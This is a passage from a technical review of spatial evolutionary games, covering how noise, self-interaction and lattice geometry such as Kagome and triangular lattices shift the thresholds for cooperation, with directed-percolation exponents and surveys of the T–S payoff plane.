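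In a simulation, either of two neighbours is equally likely to revise, so for a given K the odds from the copying formula depend only on the difference in their payoffs. At T = 0.95 and K = 0.4, a lone defector has a 0.88 probability of gaining a second defector before it switches back to cooperation. The pair of defectors then shrinks to one with probability 0.59 and grows to three with probability 0.41. Growth to three happens only because of noise, since each defector in the pair earns less than its cooperating neighbours.

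Groups of three also allow defectors to multiply. The middle defector has two defecting neighbours and earns 2T, or 1.9, while the cooperators beside it earn 3. Just under a quarter of the time, the middle defector is the next site to change, which leaves two separate defectors. These may retake the site between them or wander apart. Defectors can also decrease in number when two wandering ones meet, because one of them usually switches to cooperation soon afterwards.

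Defectors survive if splitting makes up for these mergers and for the occasional lone defector that switches back. Szabó and Tőke saw the same process in their simulations and called the small groups "gangs". Self-interaction raises the payoff of the cooperators around a group from 3 to 4, so lone defectors tend to spread above T = 1 instead of 3/4, and pairs tend to shrink below 4/3 instead of 1:

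| | A lone defector tends to spread above | A pair tends to shrink below | Measured T_c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without self-interaction | 3/4 | 1 | 0.9520 (K = 0.4) |
| With self-interaction | 1 | 4/3 | 1.2687 (K = 0.5) |

In both models, T_c1 lies about four fifths of the way from the first value to the second. Counting payoffs thus gives bounds on the threshold, but it can't determine exactly where splitting and merging balance.

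### From scattered defectors to scattered cooperators

As T rises through the interval, coexistence takes three forms. The lecture slides *Spatial evolutionary games with imitation* illustrate them with snapshots of simulations without self-interaction. At T = 0.95, single defectors and small groups of them wander through a grid of cooperators. At T = 1.01, the two strategies have roughly equal shares, and neither forms a background for the other. At T = 1.035, the cooperators form scattered colonies among defectors.

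The slides show these pictures beside a curve for K = 0.4, but at that noise T = 0.95 is slightly below T_c1, so the defectors would eventually die out. Szabó and Fáth label their picture for T = 0.95 with K = 0.1, which makes more sense. At K = 0.1, a lone defector at this temptation has only about one chance in 3,000 of switching back before it gains a companion. Mergers reduce the number of defectors but always leave one, so even rare splits can sustain the defector population.

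The same three forms appeared in Szabó and Tőke's simulations at higher values of the temptation T. With K = 0.1, groups of defectors moved around the grid at T = 1.222, cooperators occupied 51.5% of the grid at T = 1.4, and groups of cooperators remained as T approached 1.8472.

Colonies matter because a lone cooperator can't survive for long. Without self-interaction it earns 0, while each defector around it earns T. In a pair, each cooperator earns 1 and the neighbouring defectors earn T, so their payoffs are almost equal when T is just above 1. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator earns 2 while the neighbouring defectors still earn T, so the block tends to grow.

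As the block grows, however, both it and its new cooperators become vulnerable to defectors. A single new cooperator on the side of the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1. The defector in the corner between this newcomer and the block now has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, more than the newcomer and slightly more than the nearest member of the block. Hauert and Szabó, who ran their simulations on the diagonal T = 1 + r, S = -r, describe how the clusters of cooperators consequently drift at random, split, collide, merge and sometimes vanish.

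Single recruits are weak, which also helps to explain why random imitation usually supports less cooperation than imitate-the-best. When all players revise together, a row of defectors along a straight border can switch at once, and the new cooperators support one another. If players revise one at a time, the first recruit stands alone in front of the border, which soon becomes ragged. Cooperators on the border also can no longer rely on successful neighbours behind them to keep them cooperating.

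Szabó and Tőke repeated their simulations with eight neighbours plus self-interaction, the setting in which Nowak and May found chaotic coexistence from T = 9/5 to T = 2. Under pairwise imitation, T_c2 was well below that range, under 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). The two models differ in both the timing of updates and the choice of whom to copy, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributes to the drop.

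At low temptations random imitation can help cooperators instead, because it removes the lone defectors that imitate-the-best leaves frozen or blinking.

### Why both extinctions belong to directed percolation

Near either threshold one strategy is rare and can spread to a new site only from a neighbouring one, as an infection does. In the contact process, a simple model of an epidemic, infected sites infect their neighbours at some rate and recover at a rate of 1. Below a critical infection rate the disease dies out and can't return, because no infected sites remain to pass it on. Just above that rate a small share of sites stays infected.

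The contact process belongs to directed percolation, which *Nonequilibrium Critical Phenomena and Phase Transitions into Absorbing States* calls the most important class of transitions into absorbing states. Models in a class can differ in their rules and in the location of their thresholds, but they approach those thresholds in the same way. If ρ is the share of the rarer strategy and T_c the threshold at which it disappears, then close to T_c

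ρ ∝ |T - T_c|^β, with β ≈ 0.58 on two-dimensional lattices.

Each time the distance to the threshold halves, the share therefore falls by about a third. If β were 1, as it is in models without spatial correlations, the share would fall by half.

In the early 1980s, Hans-Karl Janssen and Peter Grassberger conjectured that a system belongs to the class if it meets certain general conditions. *Universality classes in nonequilibrium lattice systems* lists these as one kind of activity, short-range interactions and a continuous transition to a single absorbing state, with no extra symmetry or disorder that interferes. The lattice game has two absorbing states, but only one is within reach near each transition. It is all-defect near T_c2, where a few defectors would invade all-cooperate, and all-cooperate near T_c1, where a few cooperators would invade all-defect. No symmetry connects the two states,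 since swapping the names of the strategies changes the payoffs.

The measured exponents fit the prediction. At K = 0.5, Szabó and Tőke obtained 0.62 ± 0.05 at T_c1 and 0.59 ± 0.03 at T_c2, and at K = 0.1 they obtained 0.56 ± 0.03 at T_c2. (For K = 0.5 they print both results as limits in which the share of cooperators, c, goes to 0, but at T_c1 c must go to 1 because the defectors disappear there.) Hauert and Szabó found 0.57 ± 0.03 for the extinction of cooperators on their diagonal line. For the game without self-interaction at K = 0.4, Szabó and Fáth plotted the share of the vanishing strategy at both ends of the interval on logarithmic scales, and a slope of 0.58 matched both sets of points.

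At K = 0.1, however, Szabó and Tőke saw no power law as the defectors disappeared. They suggest that at low noise the rates of wandering, splitting and vanishing change too sharply with T. If so, the power law would hold only in a very narrow range next to the threshold. For example, raising T by 0.03 improves a pair of defectors' odds of growing rather than shrinking by a factor of about 2.5 at K = 0.1, but only 1.2 at K = 0.5. The clean result at K = 0.5 supports this explanation but does not prove it.

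Villegas and Meloni (2026), in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*, carried out a far more demanding test. They used pairwise imitation on a triangular lattice, fixed T at 1.1 and varied S instead, and found that cooperators die out when S falls below 0.03754. At that value they placed one cooperator among defectors and followed its descendants, in about 460 million runs on grids up to 4,096 sites wide. They also followed the share of cooperators from random starts. Each quantity should change as a power of time, with these exponents:

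| Quantity | Measured | Directed percolation in two dimensions | Without spatial correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any cooperators survive | -0.44 ± 0.01 | -0.4505 | -1 |
| Average number of cooperators | 0.22 ± 0.02 | 0.2295 | 0 |
| Mean square radius of surviving clusters | 1.135 ± 0.002 | 1.1325 | 1 |
| Share of cooperators from a random start | -0.45 ± 0.03 | -0.4505 | -1 |

Agreement on several exponents is much stronger evidence than a single fitted value of β, but it concerns only the extinction of cooperators. For the extinction of defectors at T_c1, the evidence is still the older fits and the general argument.

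### Large grids and long runs

The same theory explains why the thresholds are hard to measure. As T approaches T_c, the distance over which fluctuations are correlated grows as |T - T_c|^-0.733, and the population's settling time grows as |T - T_c|^-1.295. Ten times closer to T_c, the correlated regions are about 5 times wider and the settling time is about 20 times longer. If the grid widens in proportion, the simulation needs nearly 600 times as much computation. Szabó and Fáth estimated that accurately measuring a share near 1% could take several weeks on a personal computer.

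Small grids can lose the rarer strategy by chance, which makes coexistence seem to end too early. Hauert and Szabó therefore widened their grids from 400 to 1,000 sites near the threshold and lengthened the sampling from 10,000 to a million Monte Carlo steps.

A run that stops too soon may produce the opposite error, making a strategy that is slowly dying out appear to survive. Averages that include only the surviving runs can mislead too. *Prisoner's dilemma on directed networks* (Ferreira, Lipowski and colleagues, 2016) gives an example. In populations of 1,000 and 10,000 players, a small share of cooperators seemed to persist above T = 3, but the share shrank as the population grew. The threshold, T_c2 = 3.11, became clear only with a million players.

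Villegas and Meloni kept the grid's finite size from affecting the runs that began with a single cooperator by stopping every run before the cluster reached the edge. Until then, the cluster grows exactly as it would on an infinite lattice.

### What self-interaction changes

Self-interaction moves the upper threshold much further than the lower one. Ferreira and colleagues compare published values for the square lattice at K = 0.1 and find that self-interaction raises T_c2 from about 1.035 to about 1.85. The rise is even larger at the same noise, from about 1.2 to 3.11, on their own directed networks, where each player collects payoffs from four others who need not collect payoffs from that player.

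In a pair of cooperators on the square lattice, each earns 1 without self-interaction, so they outearn the surrounding defectors only when T is below 1. With self-interaction, each earns 2, and they outearn the defectors for any T below 2. Self-interaction therefore allows much smaller colonies to sustain themselves, and colonies can persist at much higher temptations.

The convention amounts to a change of game. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours and 4 - n defecting ones earns n + 1 when it also plays itself, and

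n + 1 = n × 5/4 + (4 - n) × 1/4.

The extra point is therefore equivalent to an additional quarter from every neighbour, whatever that neighbour does. Szabó and Tőke's model is the same as one without self-interaction in which R = 5/4 and S = 1/4. Dividing all payoffs by 5/4 restores R = 1 and gives S = 0.2, a temptation of 0.8T and a noise of 0.8K. Their K = 0.5 becomes K = 0.4, which happens to be the noise in the other model, so the two sets of thresholds can stand side by side:

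| Games without self-interaction, R = 1, P = 0, K = 0.4 | T_c1 | T_c2 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 0.952 | 1.073 |
| S = 0.2 (Szabó and Tőke's model, rescaled) | 1.015 | 1.332 |

With S = 0.2, the game is Harmony when the rescaled temptation is below 1 and Snowdrift when it is above 1. This border is T = 5/4 in the original units. Szabó and Tőke call it remarkable that full cooperation persisted at temptations between 1 and T_c1, and they attribute this to randomness and irrational choices. Most of that range needs no such explanation, because below T = 5/4 a player earns more by cooperating whatever its neighbours do. With n cooperating neighbours, it earns n + 1 by cooperating and nT by defecting. Only the temptations from 1.25 to 1.2687 are above this border.

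Nor does coexistence above it depend on the lattice. Suppose that each player met four random opponents and also played itself. Cooperators and defectors would then earn the same on average when the share of cooperators was

x = 1/[4(T - 1)].

At T = 1.4 this gives a cooperator fraction of 0.63, compared with the 0.515 that Szabó and Tőke found on the lattice at K = 0.1. At T = 1.6644 it gives 0.38, whereas cooperators die out on the lattice at K = 0.5. The lattice thus reduces cooperation at both temptations compared with random opponents under the same convention. The model without self-interaction is therefore better evidence that a lattice can turn the switch at T = 1 into an interval of coexistence, even though its interval is much narrower.

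Whether players should play themselves depends on what a site represents. Ferreira and colleagues justify self-interaction by treating each site as a group whose members all follow the same strategy and interact with one another. *The geometrical pattern of the evolution of cooperation* objects that self-interaction makes little social or biological sense when the sites are individuals. In that paper's simulations with imitate-the-best and eight neighbours, the same broad regimes appeared without self-interaction, but at lower temptations.

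Including self-interaction matters less as neighbourhoods grow, because the game against oneself becomes one among many. Cooperating is always the better reply up to T = 9/8 with eight neighbours, compared with 5/4 with four, and self-interaction has no effect in a large population where everyone plays everyone. On sparse networks, it still helps cooperators under other rules. Zeng, Feng and Szolnoki (2025) prove in *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* that it lowers the benefit-to-cost ratio cooperation needs when neighbours compete to fill vacant sites.

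With only four neighbours, whether players also play themselves can determine which strategy wins. At T = 1.2, which is a Prisoner's Dilemma in both models, cooperators take over the whole grid when players play themselves and K = 0.5, but defectors take it over when players don't play themselves and K = 0.4.

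## How noise and lattice geometry move the boundaries

Thresholds measured at one noise level are of little use for predicting what happens at another. Szabó and Tőke left the full diagram, with noise K on one axis and temptation T on the other, to later work. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki drew it for three lattices in their 2005 paper *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*.

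On all three lattices each player has four neighbours, so any difference between the diagrams comes from how those neighbours connect to one another. Players revise one at a time by pairwise imitation and do not play against themselves. S is set just below 0, which keeps the game a Prisoner's Dilemma, and only T above 1 is considered. The aim was to find T_c2, the temptation at which cooperators die out, for each K. The grids were 400 sites wide, and up to 2,000 wide close to T_c2.

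### The best noise level on the square lattice

On the square lattice, T_c2 starts at 1 when K is close to zero, peaks near K = 0.32 and falls back towards 1 as K grows. Szolnoki and colleagues report a peak value of 1.078. At a fixed T slightly above 1, raising the noise therefore first lets cooperators survive and then eliminates them. At T = 1.03, Szabó and Fáth found cooperators only between K = 0.0841 and K = 1.151.

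Two encounters on the border between the strategies help to explain this. In one, a cooperator and a defector have three cooperating neighbours each, so at T = 1.03 they earn 3 and 3.09. In the other, the cooperator has three and the defector only two, so they earn 3 and 2.06. The copying formula gives the odds that the higher earner's strategy replaces the other rather than the reverse:

| K | 3 against 3.09: odds for the defector | 3 against 2.06: odds for the cooperator | Long-run outcome |
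|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90 to 1 | practically certain | all defect |
| 0.3 | 1.35 to 1 | 23 to 1 | both survive |
| 3 | 1.03 to 1 | 1.37 to 1 | all defect |

At low noise, the defector wins every near-tie in payoff, however small its lead. At K = 0.3, near-ties are decided almost at random, but a lead worth one cooperating neighbour still affects which strategy is copied. Wu and Holme (2009), in *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma*, add that border cooperators earn more than border defectors on average, but the highest earners on the border are defectors with three cooperating neighbours. With little noise, neighbours almost always copy those few defectors. In Wu and Holme's simulations, the share of cooperators was highest at about K = 0.3.

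The same reasoning predicts that near K = 0 the boundary is a straight line starting at T = 1. Once K is small enough, large leads always decide the outcome, and near-ties depend only on the ratio (T - 1)/K. *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szolnoki and Szabó, 2007) reports this straight line. The published values fit it, with T_c2 - 1 at about 0.36K for K = 0.0841 and 0.35K for K = 0.1.

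Wu and Holme argue that at high noise, payoffs hardly influence copying, so border cooperators gain little from earning more. This explanation is incomplete, since defectors lose the benefit of their payoffs too. The cooperators' payoff lead also disappears. In a steady mixture, the number of neighbouring cooperator–defector pairs stays constant. If copying is almost random, this requires border cooperators and border defectors to have, on average, the same number n of cooperating neighbours. The cooperators then earn n and the defectors nT, so defectors have the advantage as soon as T exceeds 1. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the grid, and T_c2 does fall to 1 at high noise on all three lattices of the 2005 paper.

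### Cliques and corner-sharing triangles

The second lattice consists of four-site cliques. Each player has three neighbours who are also one another's neighbours, plus one in another clique. This lattice's T_c2 curve is almost identical to the square lattice's.

The third, the Kagome lattice, consists of triangles that share corners, so each player belongs to two triangles. Here T_c2 is 3/2 at K = 0 and falls steadily as K rises. At T = 1.4, cooperators survive on the Kagome lattice if there is little noise, but they die out on the square lattice at every noise level.

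Counting payoffs shows why T_c2 on the Kagome lattice is exactly 3/2 at K = 0. Without noise, only the ranking of payoffs matters. A cooperator next to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours, so above T = 1 the ranking can change only at T = 3/2, 2 and 3, and T_c2 must be one of these values or 1. On the square lattice it is 1, so cooperators die out as soon as a defector earns more than a cooperator with the same number of cooperating neighbours. On the Kagome lattice, cooperators survive until a defector with two cooperating neighbours earns more than a cooperator with three, which happens when T exceeds 3/2.

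Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain how cooperators manage this by following a single triangle of them among defectors:

1. Each of the three cooperators earns 2, and each defector next to them earns T. One of these defectors soon copies its cooperating neighbour.
2. The recruit has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, so it is likely to switch back. Meanwhile the corner that it copied earns 3.
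3. The third member of the recruit's triangle is still a defector. It has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2T, but it also touches the corner that earns 3. If T is below 3/2, it may copy that corner before the recruit switches back.
4. The new triangle is now complete. Its members all earn at least 2, which protects them from the defectors around them, and the process can repeat.

Vukov and colleagues call the third step very probable. It is less likely at very low noise, because three of the recruit's four neighbours would turn it back into a defector, while only one of the remaining defector's four neighbours would turn that defector into a cooperator. Each attempt therefore succeeds about one time in four. A failed attempt leaves the original triangle intact, since no nearby defector earns enough to invade it.

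On the square lattice, a failed attempt can shrink a 2×2 block, because a recruit on the block's side raises the payoff of the defector in the corner beside it, and that defector can then replace a member of the block. The cliques fail for a different reason. A recruit's clique mates have no link to the clique that it copied, so their only cooperating neighbour is the recruit, which earns 1 while they earn T.

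On the Kagome lattice, cooperation stops spreading where two branches of cooperating triangles meet, because a defector between them has cooperating neighbours on both sides and earns too much to switch to cooperation. This blocking balances the spread, so cooperators and defectors coexist instead of cooperators taking over.

### How well the triangle conjecture has held up

Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki conjectured that cooperators survive above T = 1 at vanishing noise only if overlapping triangles span the whole structure. The conjecture covers lattices of two or more dimensions and random graphs in which every player has the same number of neighbours. Having many triangles is not enough. On the clique lattice, half of all pairs of a player's neighbours are themselves neighbours, compared with a third on the Kagome lattice, but of the two, only the Kagome lattice sustains cooperation at low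 noise.

The 2005 paper and Szabó and Fáth's review report these outcomes:

| Structure | Neighbours | Do overlapping triangles span it? | Cooperators at T just above 1 as K goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4 | no triangles | die out |
| Four-site cliques | 4 | only within cliques | die out |
| Honeycomb | 3 | no triangles | die out |
| Cubic | 6 | no triangles | die out |
| Random graph | 4 | almost no triangles | die out |
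| Kagome | 4 | yes | survive |
| Random graph of corner-sharing triangles | 4 | yes | survive |
| Triangular | 6 | yes | survive |
| Square with diagonal neighbours | 8 | yes | survive |
| Body-centred cubic | 8 | no triangles | survive |

The body-centred cubic lattice with eight neighbours (last row) contains no triangles, because cube corners have only cube centres as neighbours and centres have only corners. Yet both works list it among the structures that triangles span. Either cooperators survive there without triangles, which would refute the "only if" part of the conjecture, or the simulated lattice had different links from those the description implies. Neither work gives enough detail to tell which.

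The best evidence for the conjecture comes from structures in which every site has four neighbours, since adding neighbours also changes which payoffs are possible. Vukov and colleagues compared two such random graphs. On the one without triangles, T_c2 peaked near K = 0.37 and fell to 1 at both extremes of K, as on the square lattice. On the one made of corner-sharing triangles, T_c2 fell steadily as K rose from zero, as on the Kagome lattice. Its T_c2 was even higher than the Kagome lattice's, apparently because longer loops cause more blocking. Above about K = 0.4, however, the graph without triangles had the highest T_c2 of the four structures, so triangles are an advantage only at low noise.

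Wu and Holme independently tested the conjecture on the Kagome lattice and on the square lattice with four and with eight neighbours. As the noise approached zero, cooperators died out only on the four-neighbour square lattice, as the conjecture predicts. But a lattice with a higher threshold T_c2 did not always have a larger share of cooperators. At T = 1.1 and K = 0.3, the share was larger on the eight-neighbour square lattice than on the Kagome lattice, although the Kagome lattice had the higher T_c2.

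Noise also affects the share of cooperators differently from the threshold. The 2005 paper describes cooperation on lattices like Kagome as greatest without noise, but at T = 1.04 Wu and Holme found the largest share on the Kagome lattice at an intermediate K. At T = 1.17, Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, found two peaks in the share with a shallow dip between them. So some noise can raise cooperation even where triangles span the lattice, although cooperation there does not require it.

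In public goods games, cooperators pay into a common pot, and all members of the group share the multiplied contents equally. Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, began with groups of two. After rescaling, this is the game on the diagonal T = 1 + r, S = -r, so it tests the conjecture with S clearly below 0. The square and honeycomb lattices again had a noise level at which cooperators survived best, and the triangular lattice did not. When each group instead contained a player and all its neighbours, the optimum disappeared from the square and honeycomb lattices as well. The paper attributes this to joint group membership, which links players who are not neighbours and so in effect creates triangles.

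*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) compared lattices at K = 0.001 in a version where each player's payoff comes only from the group centred on itself. When cooperators got back less from their own contributions than they put in, they died out on the square lattice with four neighbours but could coexist with defectors on the Kagome, triangular and eight-neighbour lattices. On the honeycomb lattice, a few clusters of cooperators from the random start survived but could neither grow nor shrink. The honeycomb has no triangles, so this is a mild exception to the pattern that cooperators survive only on lattices with triangles. The test of that pattern is also indirect, because a cooperator in this game gets back part of its own contribution, much as in models with self-interaction.

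### A chain with four neighbours

If players stand in a line and interact only with the player on either side, a cooperator next to a defector earns at most 1 and the defector earns at least T, so cooperators die out at any T above 1. If players also interact with the next-nearest players, everyone has four neighbours and the line becomes a chain of overlapping triangles, each made of three consecutive players. By the triangle argument alone, cooperators should survive at low noise, but the 2005 paper reports a direct switch from all-cooperate to all-defect and treats the chain as an exception to the conjecture.

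Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki (2007), in *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on the Newman-Watts networks*, studied this chain with 100,000 to a million players and found that the direct switch occurs only above about K = 0.15. At lower noise, T_c1 and T_c2 separate, and both strategies survive between them. They meet at about T = 1.05. Both boundaries approach 1 as K goes to zero, so the chain remains an exception in that limit.

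On the chain at T = 1.03, defectors take over when the noise K is below 0.079, close to the square lattice's threshold of 0.0841. As the noise increases further, the two strategies first coexist, then cooperators take over completely, and finally defectors take over again. Cooperators can therefore eliminate defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma on the chain, which doesn't happen at this temptation on the square lattice without self-interaction.

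Vukov and colleagues attribute the chain's behaviour to its single dimension, because advancing fronts of cooperators and defectors can't go around each other and must collide. To test this, they added a few random long-range links, up to one for every ten original links, and scaled payoffs so that having an extra neighbour would not in itself increase a player's payoff. Even with one extra link for every fifty, coexistence extended over the whole range of noise they studied. With more than roughly one for every twenty-five, T_c2 also stayed above 1 as K went to zero. The triangles therefore appear to have the effect that the conjecture predicts once the fronts can bypass each other.

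### The boundary below T = 1

The 2005 diagrams begin at T = 1, so they show T_c2 but include T_c1 only where it lies above 1. Later diagrams from the same group show both boundaries. Szolnoki and Szabó drew them for the square and Kagome lattices, and Szolnoki and colleagues mapped the share of cooperators across the whole region.

On the square lattice, T_c1 is close to 1 at very low and very high noise and dips to 0.940 in between, nearly mirroring T_c2. At a fixed T slightly below 1, raising the noise therefore first lets defectors survive and then eliminates them. With S = 0 and four neighbours, no noise level produces coexistence outside the range T = 0.940 to 1.078.

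The behaviour of the wandering defectors near T_c1 explains the boundary at low noise. Below T = 1, they multiply only through copying mistakes, which stop as K goes to zero. Without these mistakes, defectors can merge but not split, so their share shrinks. At high noise, cooperators and defectors at the border again earn n and nT on average, which favours cooperators when T is below 1.

T_c1 approaches 1 at both ends of the noise range on the Kagome lattice too, even though T_c2 does not. A pair of defectors can convert the cooperator at the third corner of their triangle, because it has only two cooperating neighbours left. But three defectors in a triangle earn 2T each, against 3 for the cooperators around them, and they soon shrink back to a pair. Triangles therefore help cooperators spread at low noise without giving defectors a matching advantage below T = 1.

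Szolnoki and colleagues also let players copy each other's noise levels, K, along with their strategies. On the square lattice at T = 1.05, a population that started with five values of K had only one left after about 1,000 Monte Carlo steps. The surviving value was close to the one at which cooperators are most numerous. Below T = 1, selection favoured the lowest K in the coexistence range, at the edge where defectors disappear.

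The return to T = 1 at high noise depends on all players having equal influence. Szolnoki and Szabó chose half the players at random and made other players only a tenth as likely to copy them. Both boundaries moved up on both lattices, and they met above T = 1 as K grew. The change had no effect as noise approached zero. Making half the players slower to copy others, instead of harder to copy, had almost no effect. Szolnoki and Szabó could not find a simple explanation of how unequal influence supports cooperation.

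## Simulated maps of all four games

The S = 0 line is only a border between games, so some researchers have simulated the whole T–S plane, with a separate batch of runs for each pair of payoffs.

### An early survey and its short runs

Hauert varied S and T from -5 to 5 in steps of 0.2, which gives 2,601 games. Each run used a 51×51 grid and started with 20% or 80% cooperators. After 24 generations, Hauert averaged the share of cooperators over another 24, and made ten such runs for each game. The survey covered four and eight neighbours, synchronous and asynchronous updating, and three copying rules: imitate-the-best, imitate-the-better and the proportional rule.

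In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators did well only near T = 1 and S = 0, roughly where a block of cooperators can grow under imitate-the-best. Such growth requires T < 2 + 2S with four neighbours and T < S + 5/3 with eight. The textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 lie outside both areas, as does the milder version with a temptation of 4, which rescales to T = 1.5 and S = -0.5. Random copying made the areas smaller still, and under the proportional rule cooperators could hardly persist in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Snowdrift, the lattice usually reduced cooperation.

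The lattice had its largest effect in the Stag Hunt. Under imitate-the-best, cooperators took over across a much wider range of payoffs. Under the two random rules, the starting share of cooperators mattered less than in a well-mixed population, so cooperators won more games from a start of 20% and fewer from a start of 80%.

Hauert considered the general conclusions robust because they held for both neighbourhoods and barely depended on whether players updated together or one at a time. Roca and colleagues later called the survey preliminary and inconclusive. They objected mainly that grids of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle under random rules, and Hauert's runs stopped after 48. Hauert had chosen short runs so that no strategy could spread across the whole grid and be affected by its finite size. Roca and colleagues reply that near the boundary between full cooperation and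 full defection, clusters have to grow across the whole grid before the outcome is known. Size effects should instead be checked with a larger grid.

The objection matters especially for coexistence, because an unfinished takeover looks like a lasting mixture. Hauert had warned that some runs near the boundary would need an extremely long time, and that the method tended to overestimate the rarer strategy.

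The two surveys differ less on robustness than Roca and colleagues suggest. Roca and colleagues present their results as refuting the claim that space helps cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma whatever the update rule. But Hauert found only that the timing of updates made almost no difference, which the later survey mostly confirms, and also reported that random copying shrinks the cooperative area.

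Their disagreement about the Stag Hunt is harder to settle. With longer runs, Roca and colleagues found that an eight-neighbour lattice increased cooperation from starts of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, and they did not see the losses Hauert had found from a high start. But their map stops at S = -1. At T = 0 and S = -3, a well-mixed population goes to full cooperation from any start above 75%, so a lattice that starts at 80% could easily do worse. Within their map, a well-mixed population starting at 80% already reaches full cooperation in seven eighths of the Stag Hunt games, which leaves little room for a loss.

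### One average for each game

Roca and colleagues sampled T from 0 to 2 and S from -1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, so each of the four games fills a square of the same size. They ran 100 simulations at each of the 1,681 points, with 10,000 players and 10,000 steps, and normally started with half the players cooperating. The lattices had four, six or eight neighbours. To separate the effects of space from those of having a few fixed partners, they also ran controls on random graphs in which every player had the same number of neighbours as on the lattice.

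They summarised each square by its average final share of cooperators. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*, print these averages for the eight-neighbour lattice, and the values for a well-mixed population come from Roca and colleagues' main survey:

| Half cooperators at the start | Harmony | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
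| Well mixed | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Eight neighbours, replicator rule | 1 | 0.832 | 0.406 | 0.038 |
| Eight neighbours, imitate-the-best | 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.611 | 0.204 |

In the Stag Hunt, the lattice produces a large gain under both rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gain is more than five times larger under imitate-the-best than under the replicator rule, which leaves almost the whole square to defectors. In the Snowdrift column, the difference between the two rules explains an apparent contradiction in earlier work. Killingback and Doebeli used imitate-the-best in 1996 and found that space helps cooperators in this game, while Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule in 2004 and found that it often hurts them.

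The condition for a straight border of cooperators to advance, T < S + 5/3, explains most of the imitate-the-best row. It holds in a triangle covering 2/9 (0.222) of the Prisoner's Dilemma square, and in all but one corner of the Stag Hunt square, or 17/18 (0.944) of the area. These would be the average fractions of cooperators if cooperators took over wherever their borders could advance and lost everywhere else. The simulations gave 0.204 and 0.95. With six neighbours, the condition becomes T < S + 2, which holds in half of the Prisoner's Dilemma square and throughout the Stag Hunt square.

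The replicator rule has no such line, because its boundary between full cooperation and full defection moves with the starting share of cooperators. Under imitate-the-best, the boundary stayed in place for starting shares from 1/3 to 2/3. A few small clusters are enough for cooperation to spread under that rule, since a 2×3 block of cooperators can grow whenever a straight border can advance.

### How much the copying rule matters

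Roca and colleagues tried three more random rules. The multiple replicator rule, under which a player checks all its neighbours instead of one, hardly changed the results. Under the Moran rule, which resembles Hauert's proportional rule, the lattice still helped cooperators in the Stag Hunt, but only weakly.

The weak effect may come from how the Moran rule handles negative payoffs. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the rule first adds to every payoff a constant equal to the number of neighbours times the size of the possible loss. With eight neighbours and S = -0.5, the constant is 4. At T = 0.5, a cooperator on a straight border earns 3.5 and the defector facing it earns 1.5. After the addition, their weights are 7.5 and 5.5, so the cooperator's advantage shrinks from more than two to one to about 1.4 to one. Lowering S further increases the constant, so payoffs influence copying less.

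Results under pairwise imitation depend in the same way on how strongly payoffs count. At K = 0.1 the map for eight neighbours looks much like the one for the replicator rule. As K rises to 1 and then to 10, the lattice's effect gets weaker and more symmetrical. If the lattice helps cooperators in a Stag Hunt game, it then also helps them in the Snowdrift game that mirrors it across the line S + T = 1, and likewise if it hurts them. Calculations for very weak selection on random graphs show the same symmetry.

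In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a large benefit seems to require imitate-the-best, but not every player has to use it at every update. In the second paper, each player follows the replicator rule with some probability at each update and imitate-the-best otherwise. At T = 1.1 and S = -0.7, either rule alone leads to full defection on the eight-neighbour lattice, but a wide range of mixtures leads to almost full cooperation.

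Under imitate-the-best alone, a straight border between cooperators and defectors does not move at these payoffs, because a cooperator on the border earns 5 + 3S, or 2.9, and a defector earns 3T, or 3.3. The replicator rule occasionally converts a player and makes the border uneven. Some cooperators then have six cooperating neighbours and earn 6 + 2S, or 4.6, while the best-placed defectors beside them have four and earn 4T, or 4.4. Those defectors become cooperators the next time they use imitate-the-best, and the conversions spread along the border until the cooperators have advanced by one row.

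Such a cascade occurs when 6 + 2S > 4T, or 2T - S < 3. This condition holds in exactly a quarter of the Prisoner's Dilemma square and in the whole Stag Hunt square. When a tenth of updates used the replicator rule, the measured averages were 0.251 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.998 for the Stag Hunt. When half of them did, the Prisoner's Dilemma average fell to 0.222. Roca and colleagues explain that uneven borders then let defectors invade above T = 4/3. Removing that part of the triangle where the condition holds leaves 2/9 of the square, which matches the measured 0.222. Even when only one update in ten used imitate-the-best, the Prisoner's Dilemma average was 0.146, nearly four times the value for the replicator rule alone.

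### Lattices against random graphs

With four neighbours, the square lattice gave much the same results as the random graph under both the replicator rule and imitate-the-best. With six or eight neighbours, the lattice produced far more cooperation in the Stag Hunt. Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to triangles, in which two of a player's neighbours are also linked to each other. The square lattice with four neighbours has none, and large random graphs have almost none. On the lattices with six and eight neighbours, 40% and 43% of the pairs of a player's neighbours are linked, respectively.

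They explain the effect by the share of cooperators among each player's neighbours. In a random starting pattern, some cooperators have many cooperating neighbours and earn well, so a defector beside them is likely to copy them. If the lattice contains triangles, the new cooperator is linked to some of those neighbours too, so it starts with a favourable neighbourhood and can pass cooperation on. On a graph without triangles, its only cooperating neighbour may be the player it copied.

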